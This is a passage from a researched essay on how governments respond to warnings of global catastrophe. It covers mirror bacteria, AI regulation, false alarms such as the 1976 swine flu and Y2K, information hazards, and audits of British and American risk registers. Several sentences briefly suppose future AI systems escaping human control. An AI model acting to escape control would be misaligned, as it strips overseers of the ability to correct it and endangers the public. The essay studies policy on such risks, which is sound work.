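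Experiments can test whether extinction warnings make readers care less about present harms, but there is little sign of this effect in legislation. The EU AI Act deals mostly with current uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) describes new bills on chatbots, deepfakes and data centres in a single week of July 2026. Lawmakers have found it easier to act on present harms, which have identifiable victims, than on extinction. The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms has more force for summits and testing institutes, where officials have limited meetings and staff and must choose what to study.

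### Whether warnings or visible capability moved officials

The timing of AI policy suggests that governments responded more to visible capability than to warnings. Seven decades of warnings produced almost no policy, and then governments held a summit within a year of ChatGPT's release. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them as those models became prominent.

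AI's capability only partly explains why officials at Bletchley discussed catastrophe. The faults people could see in ChatGPT were that it invented facts and helped students cheat. The idea that its successors might escape human control came from researchers who had worked on the problem for years and could explain it when ministers asked. Vaccine funding after the Ebola epidemic followed a similar pattern.

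Governments have not become steadily more cautious as AI has become more capable. Models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, but over the same period the American government introduced reporting requirements and then repealed them. Officials who see an impressive system may be frightened by it, but they may also decide that their country must not fall behind.

Mirror bacteria are a clearer case than advanced AI of a warning having an effect by itself, because officials had no existing capability to observe. But the effect was much smaller. It amounted to a footnote, in a policy about something else, on research that nobody was known to be doing. Adam Day of the United Nations University told GESDA's audience that governments often regulate a technology seriously only after markets depend on it. He said the problem with climate change was "policy lag", not a lack of anticipation.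 Mirror bacteria are so far an exception to the pattern Day described, perhaps because no market for them exists.

### Whether profit explains the difference

The simplest explanation for the contrast is money. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying scientific curiosity. The main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort to speed up the creation of mirror bacteria might cost $500 million to $1 billion, a large sum for a product with no obvious buyers. AI already sells well. The chipmaker Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data centre products in its 2025 financial year, mostly for AI.

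Within each field, limits are also weaker where money is at stake, as would be expected if profit matters. Scientists readily gave up mirror bacteria, which have little value, but they protect work on mirror molecules, which could become drugs. They disagree most about the mirror ribosome, which would be useful for making those drugs. In AI, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and would cost companies much less.

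The American policy of July 2026 covers both technologies but treats them differently. It prohibits funding for mirror organisms, but it leaves purely computational biology largely alone and asks officials to monitor how AI and biology combine. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also points out this gap. The commercial value of AI may be part of the reason. Another reason is that a computer model cannot infect anyone, and the policy does apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous organism that a model has designed.

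Profit cannot be the whole explanation, however. Mirror bacteria were no more profitable in 2019, when public funders were paying for work towards them, and restraint came only after scientists made a detailed case for it. CFCs were profitable, and governments phased them out once substitutes were in prospect. Ordinary chemistry can substitute for mirror bacteria. Narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits of more capable AI, but nobody has an equally good substitute for it.

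Military advantage would produce much the same pattern as profit. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that many countries refused to give up the option of building nuclear weapons because the weapons gave their owners strategic power. A mirror bacterium would be a poor weapon, since it would spread to the attacker's own people and crops. Governments see AI as a source of both wealth and military strength, so comparing AI with mirror bacteria cannot show whether profit or military advantage matters more.

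The number of possible builders also matters. At the GESDA event, someone in the audience asked how the rest of the world could hold states to an agreement if only twelve could afford the research. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the twelve has a 98% chance of keeping to a ban for ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is:

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78, or 78%

With 50 equally reliable laboratories, it would be about 36%. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports the UN board's warning that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen the range of people who might try. Restraint that works now, among a few specialists who know one another, could therefore fail later even if the value of mirror bacteria stayed the same.

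AI researchers also disagree more about the danger than the biologists do, and "superintelligence" is harder to define in law than a bacterium made of reversed molecules. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the contrast is due to money. A better test would come if someone found a valuable drug that only mirror bacteria could make cheaply. The scientists who have given up trying to make these bacteria would then, for the first time, have to turn down a profit.

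## False alarms and warnings that did harm

Scientists gave up mirror bacteria at little cost, so not much will have been lost if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. Acting on other warnings can cost billions and sometimes lives. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avert if the threat is real. On average, acting saves p × L, so it is worthwhile when that exceeds C. In other words, act when:

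p > C / L

Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on precautions that would avert a loss of £200 billion. The precautions cost 0.5% of the loss, so the government should act if the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. Suppose it then receives 100 unrelated warnings of this kind, each with a 1% chance of being right. Acting on all of them costs £100 billion and averts, on average, one loss of £200 billion. The policy saves twice what it costs, even though about 99 of the 100 warnings are false alarms. A government that acted only on warnings that were more likely right than wrong would ignore all 100. The greater the loss compared with the cost of preventing it, the more false alarms a good warning system will produce.

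Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients so that they miss as few real ones as possible. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse error.

The rule applies to each precaution separately, so officials can often take a cheap one immediately and wait for better evidence before taking an expensive or dangerous one.

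### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 influenza spread among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died after a forced night march. He and several others had a new strain similar to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that it had spread among more than 200 recruits. David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the entire population. He argued in a memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

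President Gerald Ford had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not resume production for several months. Ford announced the vaccination campaign on 24 March, and Congress soon provided the money.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recount that the campaign vaccinated 45 million people in 10 weeks on a budget of $137 million. The pandemic it was meant to prevent never came, and the vaccine cannot be the reason, because the new strain had stopped spreading before vaccination began that autumn. This makes the case an unusually clear false alarm.

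Some vaccinated people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) identified 532 patients who had recently been vaccinated. Some would have fallen ill anyway, and the study estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases among 45 million people. Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives a reported total of 25 deaths. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December.

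The decision could have been right despite those deaths. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and the vaccine would have saved half of them. If we count only deaths, the campaign was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 25/50,000, or one in 2,000. But the government could instead have made the vaccine and stored it, as a member of its advisory committee suggested in March and the polio vaccine pioneer Albert Sabin suggested in May. Stockpiling would have avoided nearly all the harm and kept much of the protection.

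Sencer and Millar reply that influenza might have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. This is a serious argument, since the actual campaign took 10 weeks to reach about a fifth of the population. But the case for vaccinating everyone weakened with each month that passed without an outbreak. Sencer and Millar also acknowledge that making the campaign a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop. They ran the campaign, and Sencer lost his job over it, so they are well informed but not impartial.

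Public support had begun to fall long before anyone reported side effects. The *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977* records that 88% of newspaper editorials favoured the programme in April and 66% in May. Vaccine manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits. Sencer and Millar believe this refusal made people think something was wrong with the vaccine. In an August Gallup poll reported by Marist Poll, only 53% of Americans planned to be vaccinated.

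The lasting damage is harder to measure. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes the view that the campaign "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Few Americans got flu vaccinations in the late 1970s, but healthy adults seldom got them before 1976 either. Officials thought the memory still mattered in 2009, when another swine flu did cause a pandemic. Relias Media reports that they published information about 1976 to reassure people about the new vaccine.

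### The year-2000 problem

Many early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so their software might treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks, power stations and missile-warning systems would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. American and Russian officers spent that night together at a base in Colorado so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for an attack. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the problem.

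The Y2K bug caused very little trouble when the year 2000 began. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome in more than 150 pregnancies, and the United States lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days. A US Senate committee called the outcome "a crisis averted". The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the repair work had been unnecessary, since countries and organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems.

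Quiggin's comparison of countries is the best evidence that Y2K was a false alarm, but it doesn't isolate the effect of spending on repairs. Countries that spent little often relied less on computers, and they used software that foreign companies had already repaired. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward before 2000 also saw some of the computers fail, so the faults were real.

Different systems justified different amounts of work. A bank that miscalculated interest on millions of accounts could have faced enormous losses, so it had good reason to check every program in advance. A school with a few office computers could have waited and repaired whatever broke. The warning was correct about the fault, but many people probably spent too much on systems whose failure would have done little harm.

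### How small a probability is small enough?

People feared that the Brookhaven collider could start a chain reaction by producing a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that converts ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One team used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the risk from ten years of experiments was below two in 100 million, a limit it called "safe and stringent".

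Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the limit by the world's population at the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. Using its most cautious assumptions, a second team put the risk of catastrophe at no more than one in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, that team had said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but it removed the phrase after Kent objected. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero.

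To find an acceptable limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, under which a risk of more than one in a million per year of killing about five people is unacceptable. Killing everyone would mean about a billion times as many deaths, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future people would lower it to 10⁻²² per year if humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years.

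Nobody could prove that an experiment meets such a standard, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument is much greater than 10⁻¹⁵, as Ord and colleagues pointed out about the Large Hadron Collider. Kent argues that physicists could at least have lowered the upper limit on the risk considerably with more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments. Some of those involved proposed an easier standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent objects that one danger does not justify adding another, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually.

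The decision rule gives a more practical answer because it includes the cost of the precaution. Suppose that another year of safety research would cost $60 million, mostly through delay, and would reveal any real danger in time. At $10 million per life, the loss of 6 billion people comes to $60 quadrillion. The research is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above:

60 million / 60 quadrillion = one in a billion

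The first team's limit was 20 times higher than that, so the limit alone could not justify refusing another year of study. If cancelling the collider would cost $6 billion, though, the threshold for cancelling would be one in 10 million. The limit is below that threshold, so the risk would be too small to justify cancelling the collider but might still be large enough to justify more study.

The rule lets anyone demand action against an absurdly unlikely threat by claiming that the loss would be large enough, a problem often called "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts that this concern is reasonable and thinks people must rely on experts to decide which threats are credible. He thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because some experts give probabilities of catastrophe that are far from tiny. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday" as fearmongering.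 He argues that sceptics need much stronger evidence than the people raising the alarm, because wrongly dismissing such a danger could be disastrous.

This is a good argument for investigating a warning, but it doesn't show what to do next. Even a 1% chance of human extinction would justify almost any expense on a precaution that worked. The harder questions are whether the 1% is believable and whether a particular precaution would prevent the disaster. For example, if one country paused AI development and the others continued, the pause might do little to reduce the risk.

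### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm does further harm if it makes people ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings offer unusually good evidence on this because American forecasters issue so many and about three-quarters are false alarms. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings from 1996 to 2004.

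*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 using the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, with other factors held constant. Longer notice reduced deaths by about as much. Forecasters therefore could not expect to reduce casualties just by issuing more warnings or fewer. They have since raised the threshold for a warning, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now miss more tornadoes as a result.

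Later studies found weaker effects or none. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents of counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report taking shelter or other precautions. Most had little idea how accurate their local warnings were, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But an earlier national survey, which Lim and colleagues describe, found that the actual share of warnings that were false alarms predicted whether people acted.

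Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight on the question of harm because they counted deaths and injuries, whereas the surveys relied on people's memories. In Lim and colleagues' sample, the false-alarm ratio also averaged nearly 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so many people near the maximum, an effect would be hard to detect. However, places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure.

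People can also tire of warnings that are accurate. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts in 2022. At first people moved quickly to safety, but the response faded over the following months, even where alerts were more reliable. It faded most where people had recently spent a long time under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. The response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also issued a special nationwide warning.

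*Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* reports a similar decline within a single emergency, the 2024 wildfires around Valparaíso in Chile. The first evacuation messages had a rapid effect and later ones had less. Many of the people willing to leave had probably already gone by then, so fatigue may not be the reason.

These findings only partly apply to global catastrophes. A household may hear several tornado warnings a year and must decide within minutes whether to shelter. A warning about an engineered pandemic goes mainly to officials, who have months or years to respond and can ask specialists to check it. Officials may still tire of repeated reports, and a scanning team that publishes 15 new issues every year could well lose its readers.

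The greater danger for rare threats is probably a single expensive false alarm that people remember for decades, as with swine flu. People may also hold it against warnings on other subjects. A critic of AI safety can cite the year-2000 problem, for example. It may also take a lifetime to learn whether a warning about a global threat was right, and critics can call it a false alarm long before then. Officials can reduce this problem by stating the probability when they issue a warning. If they say that a threat has a 2% chance of materialising, they have also told people that it probably won't.

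### Warnings that give people ideas

Correct warnings can also do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just the idea that a weapon is possible. Even discussing public information can be hazardous, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who discuss the most dangerous ones make the choice easier. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Horizon scanning is especially prone to it because its purpose is to draw attention to neglected dangers.

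In 1999 one of al-Qaeda's leaders wrote a memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul. He said the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy such weapons were to make. The group then started a small programme, which had produced no usable weapon by the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The memo is rare direct evidence of an attention hazard. But the group might have become interested without Western warnings, because a Japanese cult's attempts to make biological weapons had been in the news for several years.

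Warnings about AI may have drawn people into building it as well as criticizing it. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about the dangers of AI. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with the technology. In 2023 its head, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

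Altman had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's origins, so his account is good evidence that warnings influenced some founders, but much weaker evidence that the warnings sped up the whole field. Neural networks began to outperform older methods at recognising images in 2012, and large technology companies were soon competing to hire the researchers who built them. Most later investment came after there were products that worked. Without the warnings, different people might have led the companies, perhaps a few years later and with less interest in safety.

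Scanners can limit the harm by describing a threat in general terms, leaving out methods and giving sensitive details only to people who need them. They can also ask security specialists to read a report before publication. Deciding what to leave out is difficult. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to remove the methods from two papers on how bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. Supporters of publication argued that the details would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature.

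Secrecy can also do harm. Bostrom warns that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can draw attention to its value, much as the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, helped to make it a bestseller. Errors are also harder to correct when the reasoning is kept secret. Kent could challenge the collider teams' reasoning only because they had published it. And people can't act on lessons that nobody shares with them. Britain's local councils, for example, learned of Exercise Alice six years late.

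How much of a warning to publish depends partly on who has to act on it. The warning about mirror bacteria had to be public because it needed to reach every laboratory and funder that might support building them. But if horizon scanners find a security flaw at a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, only a few people can fix it, and publishing the flaw before they do would mainly help someone trying to steal the viruses.

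## What audits of risk registers and foresight units found

A government can use a risk register to list serious risks, rate the likelihood and impact of each, and make a department responsible for preparing. Parliament can then ask that department what it has done about the risk, whereas nobody has to respond to a horizon scan. Several British audits since 2013 have looked at what happens to a threat before and after it is added to the register.

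### Britain's register in 2026

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version. Officials choose the risks after consulting scientists, emergency planners and other specialists. A lead department is then responsible for each risk and estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Expert panels with independent chairs review these estimates, as the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

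The UK's 2026 National Risk Register has 95 entries. Each describes a reasonable worst case, which leaves out "highly unlikely extremes", according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score impact from 1 to 5, and likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. The different periods make the likelihood scores hard to compare. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, but if the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 10%, which would score 4.

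For global catastrophes, the bigger problem is that the impact scale stops at 5. A pandemic that makes half the population ill gets the same impact and likelihood scores as a major failure of the drinking water supply. Suppose two disasters both receive the top impact score. One has a 10% chance of happening within five years and would kill 2,000 people, an average of 200 deaths. The other has a 1% chance of happening in a century and would kill a quarter of Britain's 69 million people. Its chance over five years is about 0.05%, so the average is:

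0.0005 × 17 million = 8,500 deaths

The second disaster has more than 40 times the expected deaths of the first, but it scores 1 for likelihood while the first scores 4, so a planner who started with the highest scores would reach it last.

The register also covers nuclear war thinly. It includes a "nuclear miscalculation" that does not involve Britain or its allies, and gives it the same scores as river flooding, an impact of 4 and a 1–5% chance. Those scores could be reasonable for a brief exchange far away, but the impact score would be much too low if smoke from burning cities damaged harvests around the world. Scientists still dispute whether it would.

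The treatment of pandemics has clearly improved. The register now puts the chance of a pandemic caused by an unknown disease at 5–25% within five years, whereas before COVID-19 planners expected only influenza to cause a disaster on that scale. UKHSA, the government's health security agency, has also published its first separate assessment of health threats, which identifies respiratory infections with pandemic potential as the greatest threat.

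In 2026 the government added seven risks to the National Risk Register, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, and cyber attacks on water and police systems. It dropped the threat to Russian gas supplies because Britain now depends on them less, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). Several changes responded to recent events. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after a faulty software update disabled computers worldwide in July 2024, and revised the entry on power cuts after the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. These changes are sensible, but horizon scanning is supposed to find threats before they cause disasters.

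The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks in a separate document using a different method, although departments must show how these risks could make sudden emergencies worse. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. That category fits gradual job losses from AI better than it fits a system that escapes control within days.

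The guide's list of the most significant risks also leaves out asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The classified assessment may cover more, since the government keeps some sensitive risks out of the public version. The government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services, so its stockpiles and response teams could help in an unlisted emergency. They would help much less if harvests failed worldwide for several years.

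### British audits since 2013

Sir Jon Day, who then chaired the UK's Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed horizon scanning across government departments in 2013. He found that departments did plenty of it, but they worked separately and their findings often did not reach decision-makers. The government followed his main recommendation and set up a group of senior officials under the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, to direct the work and consider the results. A House of Commons committee complained in 2014 that the new programme involved too few people from outside government.

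After COVID-19, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee examined whether the UK's whole system for planning for risks could cope with extreme ones. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), draws on 85 witnesses and 99 written submissions. Members also saw a restricted version of the national risk assessment and concluded that much of it could safely be made public. They found a bias against unlikely but very harmful risks, and too little attention to how one emergency can cause another. The committee was probably more receptive to such concerns than most would have been, because one member was the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

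The committee used a near-disaster at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire to show that following the rules does not guarantee safety. In August 2019 part of the dam's spillway collapsed after heavy rain, and about 1,500 people had to leave the town below. The reservoir complied fully with the law, and its spillway should have withstood a flood expected once in 10,000 years, but the spillway failed in one expected slightly more often than once in a century. Emergency services had a map of where the water would go only because local planners had spent surplus money on one. The committee recommended making such plans compulsory.

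Members also wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, to set standards and audit departments. They asked ministers to revive a lapsed National Security Council subcommittee on emergencies and set a target for resilience spending.

They blamed low spending partly on the Treasury's discount rates, which reduce the value of future benefits. At its standard rates of 3.5% a year for 30 years and 3% after that, £100 million of damage avoided in 50 years counts as about £20 million today. Discounting matters far less for a pandemic, which could come next year, than for a slowly decaying dam, so it can't explain most of the failure to prepare for pandemics.

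In its reply, the UK Government accepted many of the recommendations and promised to consider others. It said its own reviews had already identified many of the same improvements, so the changes that followed can't all be attributed to the committee. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) noted that by January 2023 the government had appointed a head of resilience, created a resilience directorate and revived the ministerial subcommittee. A review by the Royal Academy of Engineering also led to changes in the 2023 risk assessment, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*.

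The most important proposal, to appoint a chief risk officer, made less progress. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said that this "has not happened". The witness wanted someone outside the responsible department to oversee its work, and independent experts to check both. In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged its resilience directorate with the unit that handles crises. This may help planners learn from real emergencies, but before 2020 emergencies repeatedly took staff away from pandemic planning.

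The government has since moved some way towards outside scrutiny. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office piloted panels of independent experts, who will examine preparations for the most severe emergencies. In 2026 it appointed a team to challenge its internal assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. Both steps are useful, but the Cabinet Office runs the panels and the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether departments are well prepared.

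A second House of Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, published *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026. It described the government as apparently complacent and the country as underprepared. It found dozens of committees, strategies and plans, most of them unconnected. The plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time. Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China and has had no antibiotic factory of its own since 2025. That makes it vulnerable to the loss of a trading hub, one of the issues chosen in the 2024 scan of global catastrophic risks.

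Some recommendations recur, although auditors have changed the details:

| Subject | 2013 | 2021 | November 2026 | Action by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Group of top officials under the Cabinet Secretary | Government Chief Risk Officer | Cabinet minister solely for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer | Official group set up after 2013; head of resilience appointed by 2023 |
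| Outside checks | Outside the main proposals | Independent office to audit departments | Regular publication of results against NATO's civil preparedness standards | Cabinet Office pilot of expert panels |
| Openness | Better sharing within government | Much more of the classified assessment made public | Franker warnings to the public | More detailed public register; public campaign launched in 2026 |
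| Linked emergencies | Outside the main proposals | Assessment of how risks set one another off | Planning for several emergencies at once | Departments must consider how chronic risks worsen sudden ones |

A committee may repeat a recommendation even after the government has carried it out. In *Are we ready?*, a consultant's summary with the same title as the Lords report, Williams (2026) reports that the 2026 committee again asked for a National Security Council subcommittee on resilience, this time led by a cabinet minister. Williams also reports that members want emerging risks included in national assessments, plans and exercises as soon as someone identifies them. If the government agreed, horizon scanners would have a direct route into the register.

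Peers have also repeatedly raised the idea of independent scrutiny. In the January 2023 debate, one suggested a statutory body like the Climate Change Committee, which monitors British climate policy. Another speaker made the same comparison in July 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill*. The government has been more willing to create posts and committees inside the Cabinet Office than to let an outside body assess its work.

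These audits are good evidence of gaps, since committees can question ministers and compare plans with what local responders have received, but weaker evidence for the proposed remedies. Committees hear from many people who work on resilience and want more of it, and neither Lords committee could test whether a chief officer would have prevented the failures it found. Giving a risk an owner and a high rating also does not guarantee action, as Britain's unfinished preparations for pandemic influenza showed.

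### What international documents mention and omit

In a 2020 study, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, public health researchers from New Zealand, searched the United Nations' digital library for explicit mentions of existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. Few concerned other dangers, such as engineered organisms, AI or supervolcanoes, or existential risk as a general category.

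The count shows which dangers UN documents describe in existential terms, but not how much work the UN does on each. Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called climate change an existential threat, and diplomats have described nuclear weapons that way since the Cold War, but much of the UN's work on climate and disease doesn't use such language. The sample is also so small that a few more documents on one subject could noticeably change the percentages. Boyd and Wilson's conclusion that the UN neglected the rarer threats is still plausible, because the UN has no large programme on supervolcanic eruptions, for example, that the search could have missed.

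The UN has since paid more attention to global risks in general. In 2021 Guterres proposed regular reports on them, and that proposal led to the UN's later risk surveys. But those surveys measure opinion, and no government has to act on the results.

National assessments have similar gaps. In a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson argued that these assessments omit almost all of the largest risks and seldom justify their basic assumptions. Using a set of example risks, they showed that the time horizon, discount rate, scenario and ranking rule could each affect which risks looked most important. Even under assumptions that favoured leaving out global catastrophes, such as counting only harm to people alive at the time, these risks looked far more important than their absence from most registers would suggest.

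This is a strong argument for including such risks, but the ranking depends on probabilities that nobody can check. A government could also reasonably leave out a global catastrophe that it can neither prevent nor prepare for, though few fit that description. Britain could not stop a supervolcanic eruption in Indonesia, for instance, but it could store food and plan how to ration it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared 20 national risk assessments in 2018. The assessments differed considerably in method and purpose, so a high rating in one country may not mean the same thing in another. Like the British audits, studies of published registers can't include what governments keep secret.

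### The American law and what followed

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They had to report within a year and again every ten years. Officials then had to act on the assessment by adding a strategy for such catastrophes to the federal emergency plans, testing it in an exercise and recommending further action to Congress.

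RAND published the assessment in October 2024, almost two years after the Act became law. Willis and colleagues examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, and supervolcanoes. They judged that human activity had been raising the overall risk and was likely to raise it further over the next decade, while the natural risks from space and volcanoes were fairly stable.

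For asteroids and supervolcanoes, Willis and colleagues could use physical evidence of past events to estimate how often these occur. There is no comparable record for advanced AI or a large nuclear war, so their judgements about those risks are much less certain. They recommended more research where it could reduce the uncertainty, and otherwise plans that would work despite it.

All six risks were familiar, so the assessment was closer to a risk register than a horizon scan. But it listed AI with nuclear war as a possible cause of global catastrophe, whereas Britain covers AI mainly in its analysis of chronic risks. It also covered the next 30 years, while the British register covers five at most.

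The law required a strategy and an exercise, but there is little public evidence that either has changed how FEMA prepares. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that required a national risk register for infrastructure and shifted more responsibility for preparedness to state and local governments. The shift could work well for floods and storms, but a state government can do little about nuclear winter, and it could not negotiate emergency food supplies with other countries as easily as the federal government could.

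The American government also appears to lack an important assessment of nuclear risk. A National Academies review of how officials analyse the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism found studies that answered particular questions from decision-makers but few that considered the overall risk. Officials often relied on leaders' judgement, informed by intelligence. But American intelligence agencies do not normally analyse how their own country's plans might interact with an enemy's. Estimating the risk of an accidental war well requires considering both sides, because each may react to what it thinks the other is about to do.

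The American experience suggests that a legal duty to produce an assessment can get one written, even if late. It provides much less evidence about whether a duty to act on an assessment works. Congress can check whether and when reports arrive, but it would need regular hearings or an independent auditor to judge whether a strategy had made the country safer.

### Evaluations of foresight units

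Foresight units have a harder task than the owners of a register, because they often raise issues that no department has agreed to take responsibility for. In 2009 Chris Riedy, a researcher in Sydney, reviewed the influence of futures work on public policy and sustainability and called it disappointing. The same year, Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro of the European Environment Agency reviewed evaluations of scenario planning. They found that governments used scenarios mostly in the early stages of policymaking, to define a problem or draw attention to it, and much less often to choose between policies.

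That early influence could still matter. A workshop might prompt an official to ask what would happen after a nuclear war elsewhere, and a stockpile might follow years later. An evaluator would struggle to trace the stockpile back to the workshop, so these reviews may underestimate what foresight achieved. Foresight units can also overestimate their influence when they count every reader of a report as evidence of it.

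*Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* (Monteiro and Dal Borgo, OECD, 2023) calls this difficulty the "impact gap", in which governments explore possible futures but do not connect the results to decisions. Officials may avoid risks, think mainly about the short term or work separately from other departments. Foresight reports can also arrive too late or be hard to use.

Monteiro and Dal Borgo recommend senior sponsors, clear ownership, a strong mandate, enough money and staff, and regular contact with the people who will use the results. They also want units to evaluate their own work, which few do. The advice is sensible, but they describe it as hypotheses to test. They developed the advice in a project with the Portuguese government's planning centre, and met people who ran foresight units elsewhere in Europe. People who run such units know the obstacles well but have reason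 to favour more support for foresight.

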